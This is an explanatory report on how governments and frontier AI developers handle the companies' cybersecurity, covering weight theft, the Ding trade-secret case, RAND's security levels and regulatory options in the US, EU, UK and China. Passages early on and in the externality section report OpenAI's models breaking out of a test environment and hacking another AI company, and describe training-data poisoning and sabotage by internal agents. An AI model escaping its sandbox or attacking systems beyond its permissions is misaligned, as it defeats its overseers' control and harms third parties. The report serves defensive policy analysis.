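# How governments and AI companies work together on the companies' cybersecurity

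## What AI companies must protect and why governments are involved

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that build AI models matching or exceeding the most capable ones of their time. Competitors, criminals and foreign states have reasons to want what these companies own, and some of it would be dangerous if misused. Governments have therefore taken an interest in how well the companies protect their models, code, data centres and staff. Their involvement ranges from exchanging warnings about hackers with the companies to imposing legal duties backed by penalties.

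### What there is to steal or damage

The most prized asset is a model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run and alter the model without the company's permission. A 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, called them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because they are the product of everything the company spent on data, algorithms and computing power. For a leading model, that spending runs to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers also train their models to refuse certain requests, and many of these safeguards are in the weights, according to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026). A thief could remove the safeguards and pass on an unrestricted copy.

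Algorithmic secrets are the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of their value: between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. On that trend, a rival who acquired a year's worth of such techniques could match the old result with about a third of the computing power. These secrets are harder to contain than model weights, which a company can lock away on a few servers, because they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. They can leak through a conversation or a screen that someone else can see. The paper identifies 44 routes by which they might escape, and the experts consulted for it rated the routes that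 involve people as highly feasible even for unsophisticated attackers.

AI companies must protect their training data from sabotage as well as theft. Developers filter this data to remove material that would harm the model, and *AI Integrity* (2026) describes how an attacker might replace a working filter with a less accurate one, or tamper with a filter while engineers are building it. Poisoned text then gets through and shapes the model, so the company can no longer trust it even though nothing was stolen.

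The weights and the code run on large clusters of specialised chips in data centres. The design of a cluster is itself a trade secret. Some protections could be added quickly, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years.

Developers also use their own models internally, increasingly as agents that carry out tasks with access to a company's code and tools. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats these models as targets for theft and sabotage, and warns that they increase the damage a malicious employee can do. The models can also cause a security incident without an attacker. In July, for example, O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that OpenAI's systems had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company.

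AI companies must also protect the systems that serve customers, which handle their questions, files and account details. A developer cannot seal these systems off, because it sells access to them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says protection against state hackers could take years to develop, partly because the models have to stay safe while large numbers of untrusted people use them.

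### Who the attackers are

The 2024 RAND report sorted attackers by their resources, from opportunistic criminals after money to the best-funded state operations. It counted 38 distinct ways to get at model weights and estimated which attackers could manage each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. CSET is mainly concerned about theft by the Chinese Communist Party, though it also mentions other states, criminals and terrorist groups. Measures that stop a criminal gang may barely slow an intelligence service that can recruit an employee or tamper with equipment before delivery, so RAND's security levels match each grade of protection to a class of attacker.

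Insiders do not fit neatly on that scale. An employee may act alone, for a rival firm or for a government, and already has access that an outsider would have to gain.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although leading AI companies had suffered other breaches. Thefts could still have gone unreported. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a victim may never notice, and one that does has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

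### The Linwei Ding case

Theft of other AI secrets has been prosecuted, as in the case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the trial evidence summarised in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California), he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described the chips, networking hardware and software that Google uses to train and run large models. Meanwhile, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. He later founded his own company and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned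 within two weeks.

In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria left the trade-secret convictions in place and described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

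Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). That October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him under a 2023 law against trade-secret theft: his own company in Shanghai, the investment firm MiraclePlus and three partnerships tied to that firm (VOA, 2026, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*).

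After the August ruling, the case is poor evidence of a state operation against an AI company, but better evidence of how easily an insider can steal from one. The thief, who by the judge's account was not good at it, uploaded material for about eleven months to an account on his employer's own cloud service.

### Security reviews and model evaluations

News reports about governments checking AI companies tend to use "security review" for two different exercises. In the strict sense, a security review examines how well a company protects its own systems, people and models. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how other industries handle security, lists the usual tools: audits, in-person inspections and penetration tests, in which authorised hackers attack a company to find its weaknesses.

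A model evaluation, by contrast, tests what a model can do or be made to do. CSET gives examples from the US government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing and standards body, has worked with national laboratories on evaluations that use classified data to measure chemical and biological risks. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. These evaluations reveal little about a company's locks, passwords or staff vetting, so a model could pass all of them while its weights sat on a badly guarded server.

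An evaluation of a model can show how much protection it needs. Mitch and colleagues give two examples. Anthropic announced stricter protections in May 2025 when it could not rule out that its newest Claude model might help someone develop biological weapons. Google strengthened its security after concluding that a version of its Gemini model was approaching the point where it could assist damaging cyberattacks. A separate security review would be needed to assess whether the new defences were effective.

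### The case for government involvement

Companies already pay for security. The argument for involving governments is that companies would spend too little on their own, mainly because a theft also harms people outside the company. Economists call this harm an externality.

A company that considers only its own losses will turn down some security measures that would benefit society overall, because a theft can also harm outsiders. Suppose a $20 million measure would cut the probability of a theft by two percentage points, and a theft would cost the company $500 million. The measure would save the company an average of $10 million (2% of $500 million), which is less than its price, so the company declines it. If the theft would also do $2 billion of harm to others, the average saving to everyone, including the company, would be $50 million, and the measure would be worth buying from the public's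 point of view.

Mitch and colleagues found this logic behind existing American security rules for nuclear reactors and chemical plants. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site, and sabotage there could hurt them more than it hurt the owner. For AI, the outsiders would include people harmed by the misuse of a stolen model, and the country that lost its technological lead because of the theft. A break-in by a company's own agents raises the same problem without any theft. In CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, one expert concludes from the OpenAI incident that events inside frontier companies now clearly affect everyone outside them. Nobody has a reliable figure for *E*.

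Competition makes matters worse because security work takes time and gets in researchers' way, so a company that does it thoroughly may fall behind one that does not. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees of frontier developers who described a lax approach to safety and security, driven by reluctance to slow down. The evidence is rather thin, because the RAND team held 17 interviews in early 2025 and spoke with relatively few people then working at AI companies. But the incentive to neglect security is easy to see, and a common requirement would weaken it, provided each company trusted that its rivals had to comply too.

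Governments also collect classified intelligence on attackers that AI developers cannot access. CSET concedes that some of it is too sensitive to share, but agencies could still pass on what they have learned from running their own highly secure facilities. For the strongest protection of algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe government-standard vetting of personnel and rooms shielded against electronic eavesdropping, and they doubt that companies could arrange all of this without help. These points support government assistance but do not by themselves justify compulsion, which has to rest on the externality and the race.

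### The case against

Mitch and colleagues describe the objection that a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model doesn't need the government to tell it to prevent theft. Frontier developers have commercial and reputational reasons to protect their property, and many have the money and engineers to do it. Several have published frameworks in which they promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable.

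Rules also have drawbacks. Large companies can afford audits and paperwork that might keep small ones out of the market, which would leave the incumbents with less competition. Strict requirements could slow even rich developers, while competitors in China might work under looser ones. People also disagree about the danger itself. Regulators of nuclear power and electricity can draw on the history of those industries, but there is little precedent for a security lapse at an AI company causing serious harm to society. In 2023, Meta's chief AI scientist called fears of societal threats from advanced AI "preposterously ridiculous".

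The point about incentives holds for *L* but does not change *E*, so a company can protect its property sensibly by its own standards and still do less than the public would want. The published frameworks are not legally binding, and they differ on which capabilities should trigger more security and what that security should include. Some developers have made no public security commitments. The point about skill is persuasive for attacks by ordinary criminals, but much less so for attacks by foreign intelligence services.

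The worry about burdens is harder to dismiss, because the burden depends on how a government writes the rules. Requirements that rise with the risk a company's models pose would spare most small firms, though not a small firm with a very capable model. Much also depends on how large one thinks *E* is. Mitch and colleagues, who consider options from binding federal standards to voluntary cooperation, similarly say that people who expect catastrophic harm have grounds for stricter regulation than people who expect less.

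### Forms of engagement

In practice governments and companies can combine several kinds of engagement:

- Shared standards: officials and companies agree on what adequate protection consists of.
- Disclosure: companies describe their security practices to regulators or the public.
- Reviews and tests: auditors, inspectors or authorised hackers examine a company's defences.
- Intelligence and expertise: agencies pass on warnings and technical advice, and may help to vet staff.
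- Incident reporting: companies tell the authorities about breaches and other serious events.
- Enforcement: a regulator or industry body penalises companies that fall short, or withdraws a contract or certificate.

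## Choosing who leads and on what legal basis

Someone needs the authority to set security requirements for AI developers and check that developers meet them. A government can create that authority by statute, write it into its own purchasing contracts, leave it to an industry body, or do without it and rely on cooperation. These four options come from a RAND study by Mitch and colleagues, and most arrangements governments have set up since then resemble one of them.

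### How the RAND study compared the options

The study starts from American rules that make private firms protect dangerous sites or sensitive data. Mitch and colleagues count seven such regimes but list eight, covering chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear reactors, holders of classified contracts, other defence contractors, cloud providers serving federal agencies, health records and payment cards. In 17 interviews, they asked which protections AI companies find hardest to put in place and where federal help would be most valuable. Some federal experts were reluctant to take part because a new president was taking office at the time.

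Every regime on the list had four elements in some form:

- Leadership and capacity: a body with the legal authority, expertise and staff to run the regime.
- Security requirements: rules that specify particular controls, set a result to achieve, or rise with the risk a firm poses.
- Verification: audits, inspections, attestations (a company's own signed statements) or continuous monitoring.
- Enforcement: penalties, loss of a contract or licence, or bad publicity.

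Regimes that were weak on one of these elements tended to have more gaps in security. The choice of leader determines legal authority more directly than it determines the others. The industry body for the North American grid could not make every utility follow its standards until Congress gave it enforcement powers in 2005. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, lost its power over chemical plants when the statute granting it expired in 2023.

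Governments usually led where a failure could endanger the public or expose state secrets, while industry led where one careless firm could hurt all the others, as with payment cards. Frontier AI poses some of both risks, so precedent doesn't settle who should lead.

| Option | Who leads | Legal basis | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | An institute in the Commerce Department | New act of Congress | High | High | High |
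| Authorisation for federal use | General Services Administration | Federal purchasing rules | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium | Members' agreement | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with collaboration | No single body | None needed | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are judgements by Mitch and colleagues, who could not establish which of the older regimes protected best because firms publish so little about their security. The difference between "medium" and "medium-low" should therefore not carry much weight.

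### Government-enforced standards

Under this option, Congress would require developers of high-risk general-purpose models to protect those models against theft, misuse and sabotage. The Commerce Department's CAISI would get a new name and regulatory powers. A five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would make the main decisions on policy and enforcement.

A developer's duties would depend on how much computation it used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic steps a chip performs. Mitch and colleagues suggest three tiers:

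- Above 10²⁶ FLOPs, a developer would need a plan to withstand attacks by foreign states. It would face regular audits, continuous reporting and penetration tests by government hackers.
- Between 10²³ and 10²⁶, it would have to put a baseline set of controls in place and undergo a yearly audit.
- Below 10²³, it would register its models, meet the baseline and certify its own compliance.

Developers in all three tiers would report serious incidents within 72 hours, and their employees could report violations confidentially. A company that failed an audit would first get a list of repairs with deadlines. Fines, a halt to training and public naming would come later.

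This option rates highest for security and compliance because it covers every high-risk developer and none can opt out. It also costs industry the most. The RAND team worries that companies that didn't help write the rules might do only what the checklist requires, and that officials might lack the expertise to keep the requirements up to date.

The United States has no such law. In June 2026 a bipartisan pair of House members released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft, a text for comment ahead of a formal bill. According to the consultancy EY, it would introduce mandatory outside audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the draft outlines security testing of frontier models. The paper also mentions H.R. 6356, a bill that would require model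 evaluations, rather than security reviews, for certain models before deployment.

The European Union has gone further by giving developers a statutory duty to secure their own models. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, a tenth of the threshold for RAND's top tier. Any provider that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty has applied since August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office supervises it, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce it.

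China also relies on binding law, though mostly law written for computer networks in general. Its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to grade their systems by the harm a failure would do and protect them accordingly. The police ministry oversees the scheme, and operators of higher-grade systems must bring in licensed assessors. Separate measures from 2023 require providers of public generative AI services that could sway public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. Those measures mostly cover what the services produce, so the network rules are closer to RAND's proposal.

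### Authorisation for federal use

A government can also set terms as a customer. In the RAND design, the White House budget office would issue a policy, and federal purchasing rules would then make security authorisation a condition of selling AI to any agency. The General Services Administration would run the scheme by extending FedRAMP, its programme for approving cloud services. The scheme would need no new legislation, so it could start sooner than a regulator.

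Officials would first choose a low, moderate or high security level according to how sensitive the government's data was and what decisions the model would inform. The developer would hire an accredited outside assessor to test its security, and submit a plan showing how it met the requirements. An authorisation might last two years, with regular scans, audits and incident reports. The government could suspend or revoke it if the developer did not fix problems.

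The levels reflect the government's exposure, which is not the same as the public's. A model that handles personnel records would need at most level 3 of RAND's five security levels, even if its weights would be very dangerous if stolen. Mitch and colleagues rate the option medium throughout, mainly because developers can stay out or seek only the lowest level. They also point to a loophole. Agencies already use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through approved cloud services, so the developers can serve government customers without applying the full set of controls to the places where they build the models.

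Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Defense Department to draw up cybersecurity and physical security requirements for the AI it buys and to include them in its contracts. The requirements are to cover insider threats, tampering and theft. The act called for a progress report to Congress by June 2026. Of the American measures in force, Section 1513 is the closest to RAND's procurement option, though its effect on any company depends on the contract terms the department writes. The fiscal 2027 defence authorisation bill was still before Congress in early December 2026.

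National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, sets out the administration's own procurement policy. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, analyses it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. The government offers suppliers lucrative contracts and partnerships on security research, threat intelligence and distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs). In return, suppliers may not disable or materially change a system in use without official approval, and they can lose their contracts if they do. Nguyen wants Congress to write the memorandum's main elements into the coming defence and intelligence bills.

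Those terms mostly protect the government and do less to protect its suppliers from theft, although Nguyen notes that the required reliability depends on secure systems throughout. Procurement also brings in disputes over other issues. When Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring use of its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. A developer that loses its contracts this way is no longer bound by any security conditions in them, however valuable its weights are to a foreign intelligence service.

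### Industry certification

Developers could instead form a consortium to write a shared standard, accredit auditors and decide who passes. In the RAND version, outside security experts sit on the consortium's committees, and government officials attend without a vote. Companies join voluntarily but must then follow the rules. A member registers its models, assesses itself and hires an accredited auditor. A committee reviews the findings, a neutral panel settles disputes, and the consortium publishes the results in a register. The consortium can also suspend or withdraw a certificate and publish the reasons.

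Mitch and colleagues expect weaker standards from such a body, because strict ones would keep companies from joining. They also see advantages, because engineers at AI companies may know which measures give the most protection for the money, and people tend to follow rules they helped write. They rate the burden on industry as low in the study's summary but as moderate in a more detailed comparison later on.

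No consortium certifies frontier developers in this way. Two existing groups, the Frontier Model Forum and the Coalition for Secure AI, promote good practice and could perhaps grow into the role. The White House may also encourage such a consortium. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have such a body, which writes and enforces their rules under a federal regulator's supervision.

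The brokers' body is backed by a statute. Mitch and colleagues found that even the industry-led regimes in their sample relied on powers granted by government, and the AI sector has no such powers. An organisation that Clayton merely permitted could expel a member but could not stop that member from training models.

### Self-regulation with public-private collaboration

The lightest option sets no common requirements and has no inspector or penalties. Agencies help willing companies with standards, intelligence, penetration tests or staff vetting. This option scores lowest on security and compliance because it improves only particular areas, and only at the companies that take part.

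This is mostly current American policy. Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) invites developers to let agencies examine powerful new models before release but does not require a licence. At the White House in September, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Trump signed an accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump has called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

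On 3 December officials and company executives agreed that the accord's signatories would hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and they set January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They had not yet fully defined the "key areas" that the new internal controls should monitor, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

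The accord is a step towards certification because it includes outside auditors and published deadlines. But it creates no consortium to accredit the auditors and no certificate that a company could lose. It is also unclear how much the accord will improve cybersecurity, because auditors who "monitor model safety" may examine only how models behave and not test whether an intruder could copy the weights.

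Voluntary arrangements also make it hard for outsiders to see what companies have agreed to. *As AI models break free* (Tucker, August 2026) reported that the White House was working with companies on undisclosed safety measures and that lawmakers were attacking its strategy as "ad-hoc". According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so a company deciding whether to volunteer has to take into account that the government does not always rely on consent.

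Britain's approach is also largely cooperative, and it splits the work between two specialist bodies. The AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology ministry, tests advanced models. The government set it up without legal powers over developers, so it depends on them for access. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations of all kinds on defending their systems.

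### Which agency does what in Washington

The American division of labour is harder to follow. Executive Order 14409 spread its tasks over many agencies, and the Congressional Research Service lists who leads each:

- The NSA, the signals intelligence agency, leads on the classified tests that decide which models count as especially capable in cyber operations, and on the voluntary arrangement for seeing them before release. Under Memorandum 11 its AI Security Center also works with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI.
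- CISA leads on protecting civilian federal systems and on getting defensive tools to states, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure. It has a supporting part in the NSA's work.
- The Treasury leads on a clearinghouse for information about AI-related vulnerabilities, and on a voluntary framework for companies to disclose their models.
- The National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House, has a supporting role in several of these tasks.
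- CAISI writes guidance and evaluates models by agreement with their developers. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, contributes to the disclosure framework but leads none of the listed tasks.

None of the listed tasks is to check how well a frontier developer protects its own weights. The memorandum comes closest, but it provides for information sharing, joint testing and technical support rather than oversight. Funding is also uncertain, because the order relies on existing budgets and the Treasury made no specific request for the clearinghouse for fiscal 2027.

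On 4 October 2026 Trump added the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society. Clayton chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, an under secretary of defence. They adopted its charter at their first official meeting on 15 October and commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models.

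The charter gave the task force 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord, while Michael is building a system for companies to report breaches and other problems (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

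The task force drew criticism the day after it was announced, when Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted that CISA had no visible role in it. None of the four leaders runs an agency whose main business is cybersecurity, though Cairncross's role in the accord group partly answers this criticism. In November, experts told Geller, for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026), that without CISA the group could struggle in its work with infrastructure operators. The leaders also have to reconcile what *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) calls "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

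CISA's absence matters for AI developers too. CISA leads the government's dealings with the information technology sector, so a company with no defence business would ordinarily turn to it first. But it was already a weak partner. *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) cites unnamed sources who told Axios in May that CISA had taken a secondary role in the response to AI hacking threats and was short of resources and leadership.

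The closest thing to an official reply came before the task force was created. More than a thousand people had left CISA by June, including AI security specialists, but a senior official, Nick Andersen, told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency was ready to play a leading role in carrying out the executive order. Four months later, the White House left CISA out of the public launch of the administration's main AI project, which suggests that he had not convinced everyone there.

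### A mid-sized developer under each option

A hypothetical company has 150 employees and has trained one model using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. It sells businesses in America and Europe access to the model and has no federal contracts.

Under government-enforced standards, the company would fall in RAND's middle tier. It would have to register the model and declare the computing power used, then examine its systems, staff practices and suppliers for weaknesses and write a security plan. It would also have to put the baseline controls in place, undergo an annual audit, file quarterly reports and report any serious breach within 72 hours. It would not have to show that it could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

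Authorisation for federal use would not require the company to do anything. If a federal agency later wanted the model for personnel work, the company could apply for authorisation at the low level or decide that the sale was not worth the trouble.

Industry certification would also not apply to a small developer unless it joined. The RAND consortium requires uniform adoption, so a small member would have to meet the same standard as the largest developers. An audit that is routine for Google could take up much of a small security team's year. The developer might still join if business customers began to ask for the certificate.

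Self-regulation would impose no duties. A company could ask the government for threat warnings or a penetration test, but agencies with few staff would probably serve the biggest developers first.

In the United States, the company's position today is close to that last case, because it did not sign the accord and the executive order only invites cooperation. But because it sells in Europe and the model is above the AI Act's threshold, it must protect both the model and the infrastructure the model runs on.

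Whether America's light-touch approach is a problem depends on what the model can do, and training compute is an imperfect measure of that. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months, the requirement falls to an eighth in two years. The company's 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs would then achieve roughly what took 2.4 × 10²⁶ two years earlier, enough at that time to put a model in RAND's top tier. A law with fixed thresholds would require only baseline controls for a model that once would have needed protection against foreign states, so whoever leads such a regime needs the power to change the thresholds without going back to Congress. The RAND design gives that power to the board.

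## Agreeing on a security standard

A body with the authority to check AI developers still needs a standard to check them against. "Keep the weights safe" is too vague for an auditor to test or a company to budget for, so a standard breaks that aim down into requirements. Whoever writes the standard has to decide what to protect, which attackers to keep out, and how much freedom to leave the company in how it does so.

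### Three ways to write a requirement

A prescriptive requirement specifies the security measure a company must use. For example, it might require a developer to store model weights on servers, never on laptops, and to make everyone who handles them log in with a hardware security key. An auditor can check this quickly, and the company knows what to buy. But a company can follow every line of such a standard and still leave open an attack route that its writers did not think of.

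An outcome-based requirement specifies a result and leaves the method to the company. For example, a standard might require that ten professional hackers, hired for three months, fail to copy the model's weights. Engineers can then choose whichever defences work best for the money. But compliance is harder to prove, because a better team might still succeed.

A risk-informed requirement gets stricter as models become more dangerous. Basic controls might be enough for an ordinary chatbot, while a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would need protection against foreign intelligence services. Such a rule relies on model evaluations, so if evaluators underestimate a model's danger, the company will underprotect it.

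Most real standards mix the three. Mitch and colleagues suggest using all three in their government-enforced option. They expect industry certification to use mainly prescriptive controls, with some flexibility in how companies implement them.

RAND's 2024 report on model weights notes that general cybersecurity frameworks have moved away from fixed levels and now let each organisation define its own needs. Two companies can therefore have very different ideas of what "secure" means. This is a bigger problem for AI than for most industries because a theft could also harm people outside the company.

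### RAND's five security levels

RAND proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop. It also listed controls for each level as a rough guide to achieving that outcome.

To draw up the lists, the researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The experts helped rate how feasible each of the 38 known routes to the weights would be for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then placed defences against each route in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that route. They adjusted the results in further rounds of consultation.

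| Level | Attacker | Attacker's resources | Typical controls added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee with access | Few people with access, interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat programme |
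| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 should also have everything listed for SL1 to SL3. A company can't make up for a weakness in one area by being strong in others, because a thief needs only one way in. For example, excellent encryption does little to prevent theft if a less protected copy of the weights is on a server the company has forgotten.

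SL3 is the first level that deals with insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks for a system at SL2. The main remedies are to give fewer people access to the weights and to make those who still have it work through software that lets them use the weights but not copy them. Some of the experts wanted the number of people with access to be in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

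At SL4, a company relies on hardware instead of software for protection at the most critical points. One example is confidential computing, in which the processor decrypts data only inside a protected area that even the machine's operator cannot read. Many experts independently recommended confidential computing as the next step, although in 2024 it was not ready for everyday use with AI.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed only modestly over SL3, but they disagreed much more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. The upper levels therefore depend heavily on judgement, and RAND cautiously describes an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

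RAND also said its lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. There is no official SL3 assessment, so a company that announces it has reached SL3 has either assessed itself or hired someone to do so. The levels have been useful mainly as a shared vocabulary.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic secrets in July 2026. Their central principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people know all of it. At level 3, a company would ban removable drives, control screen captures and monitor staff for unusual behaviour. A developer could reasonably choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for algorithms, if it thought spies were more likely to target the weights.

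### What SL5 still needs

In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5. The main difficulty is that customers want to use a model over the internet, but SL5 calls for a network with no outside connections. RAND recommended developing a device like the tamper-resistant modules that banks use to guard cryptographic keys, but with an interface designed for AI. It also expected companies to need help from national security agencies.

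A more detailed plan came from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that includes security engineers from frontier developers. It wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of the standard and concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

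The draft is an overlay on NIST Special Publication 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls. An overlay selects controls from a catalogue, sets the values the catalogue leaves open and adds guidance for a particular use. Companies that already follow the catalogue can therefore see what is new in the draft.

In this design, research takes place on a network cut off from the outside world. The network contains "weight enclaves", small zones that hold the most sensitive models and run only approved, digitally signed code. Each enclave is within a single building and is shielded against electronic eavesdropping. Large transfers between enclaves must use encrypted physical drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question.

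Several parts of the design do not exist yet or may not work:

- Chips: current AI chips fall short of the requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell generation, for example, memory isolation depends on a separate processor, and the makers of commercial chips do not promise protection against physical attack.
- Incoming data: nobody has a reliable way to detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned.
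- Staff vetting: the draft sets up five tiers of private background checks, which may be no substitute for government clearance.
- Accreditation: the company's own security chief or site manager would certify its buildings. The drafters are unsure how much assurance that gives.

Some of these gaps are easier to close with government help. The NSA certifies encryption equipment to a higher standard than the draft requires, but only the government and its contractors can get it. *AI Security Priorities* goes further, saying that only a government can provide the secure sites and counterintelligence support that SL5 requires.

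Part of SL5 may be achievable sooner than it seemed in 2024. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a facility for running trained models that engineers could build now with proven technology. It would use data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction, and its most important components would be mathematically verified. The drawbacks are limited connections, fixed software and very restricted physical access. The researchers recommend the facility for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects. It would not suit a popular chatbot or protect a model during training. The facility is still a design, and the researchers propose detailed engineering and a prototype as the next step.

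The government has taken an interest in this work. NIST (2026) put the SL5 overlay on the agenda of a workshop on AI data-centre security, alongside talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and a CAISI framework for a data-centre security standard. A finished CAISI standard would fill a gap, because most existing government documents do not address AI data-centre security.

### What governments have published

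American and allied agencies have issued joint advice on AI security about once a year. In November 2023 CISA (2023) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre released guidelines for securely developing AI systems of every kind, including products built on another company's model. CISA, NSA and FBI's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is for organisations that run AI systems, especially systems that somebody else developed. In May 2025 the NSA announced joint guidance on protecting the data used to train and operate AI. A year later, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published advice on adopting AI agents.

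All of this is useful to a bank or hospital installing AI, but less useful to a company guarding a frontier model from a foreign intelligence service, because that company has rarer assets and faces stronger attackers.

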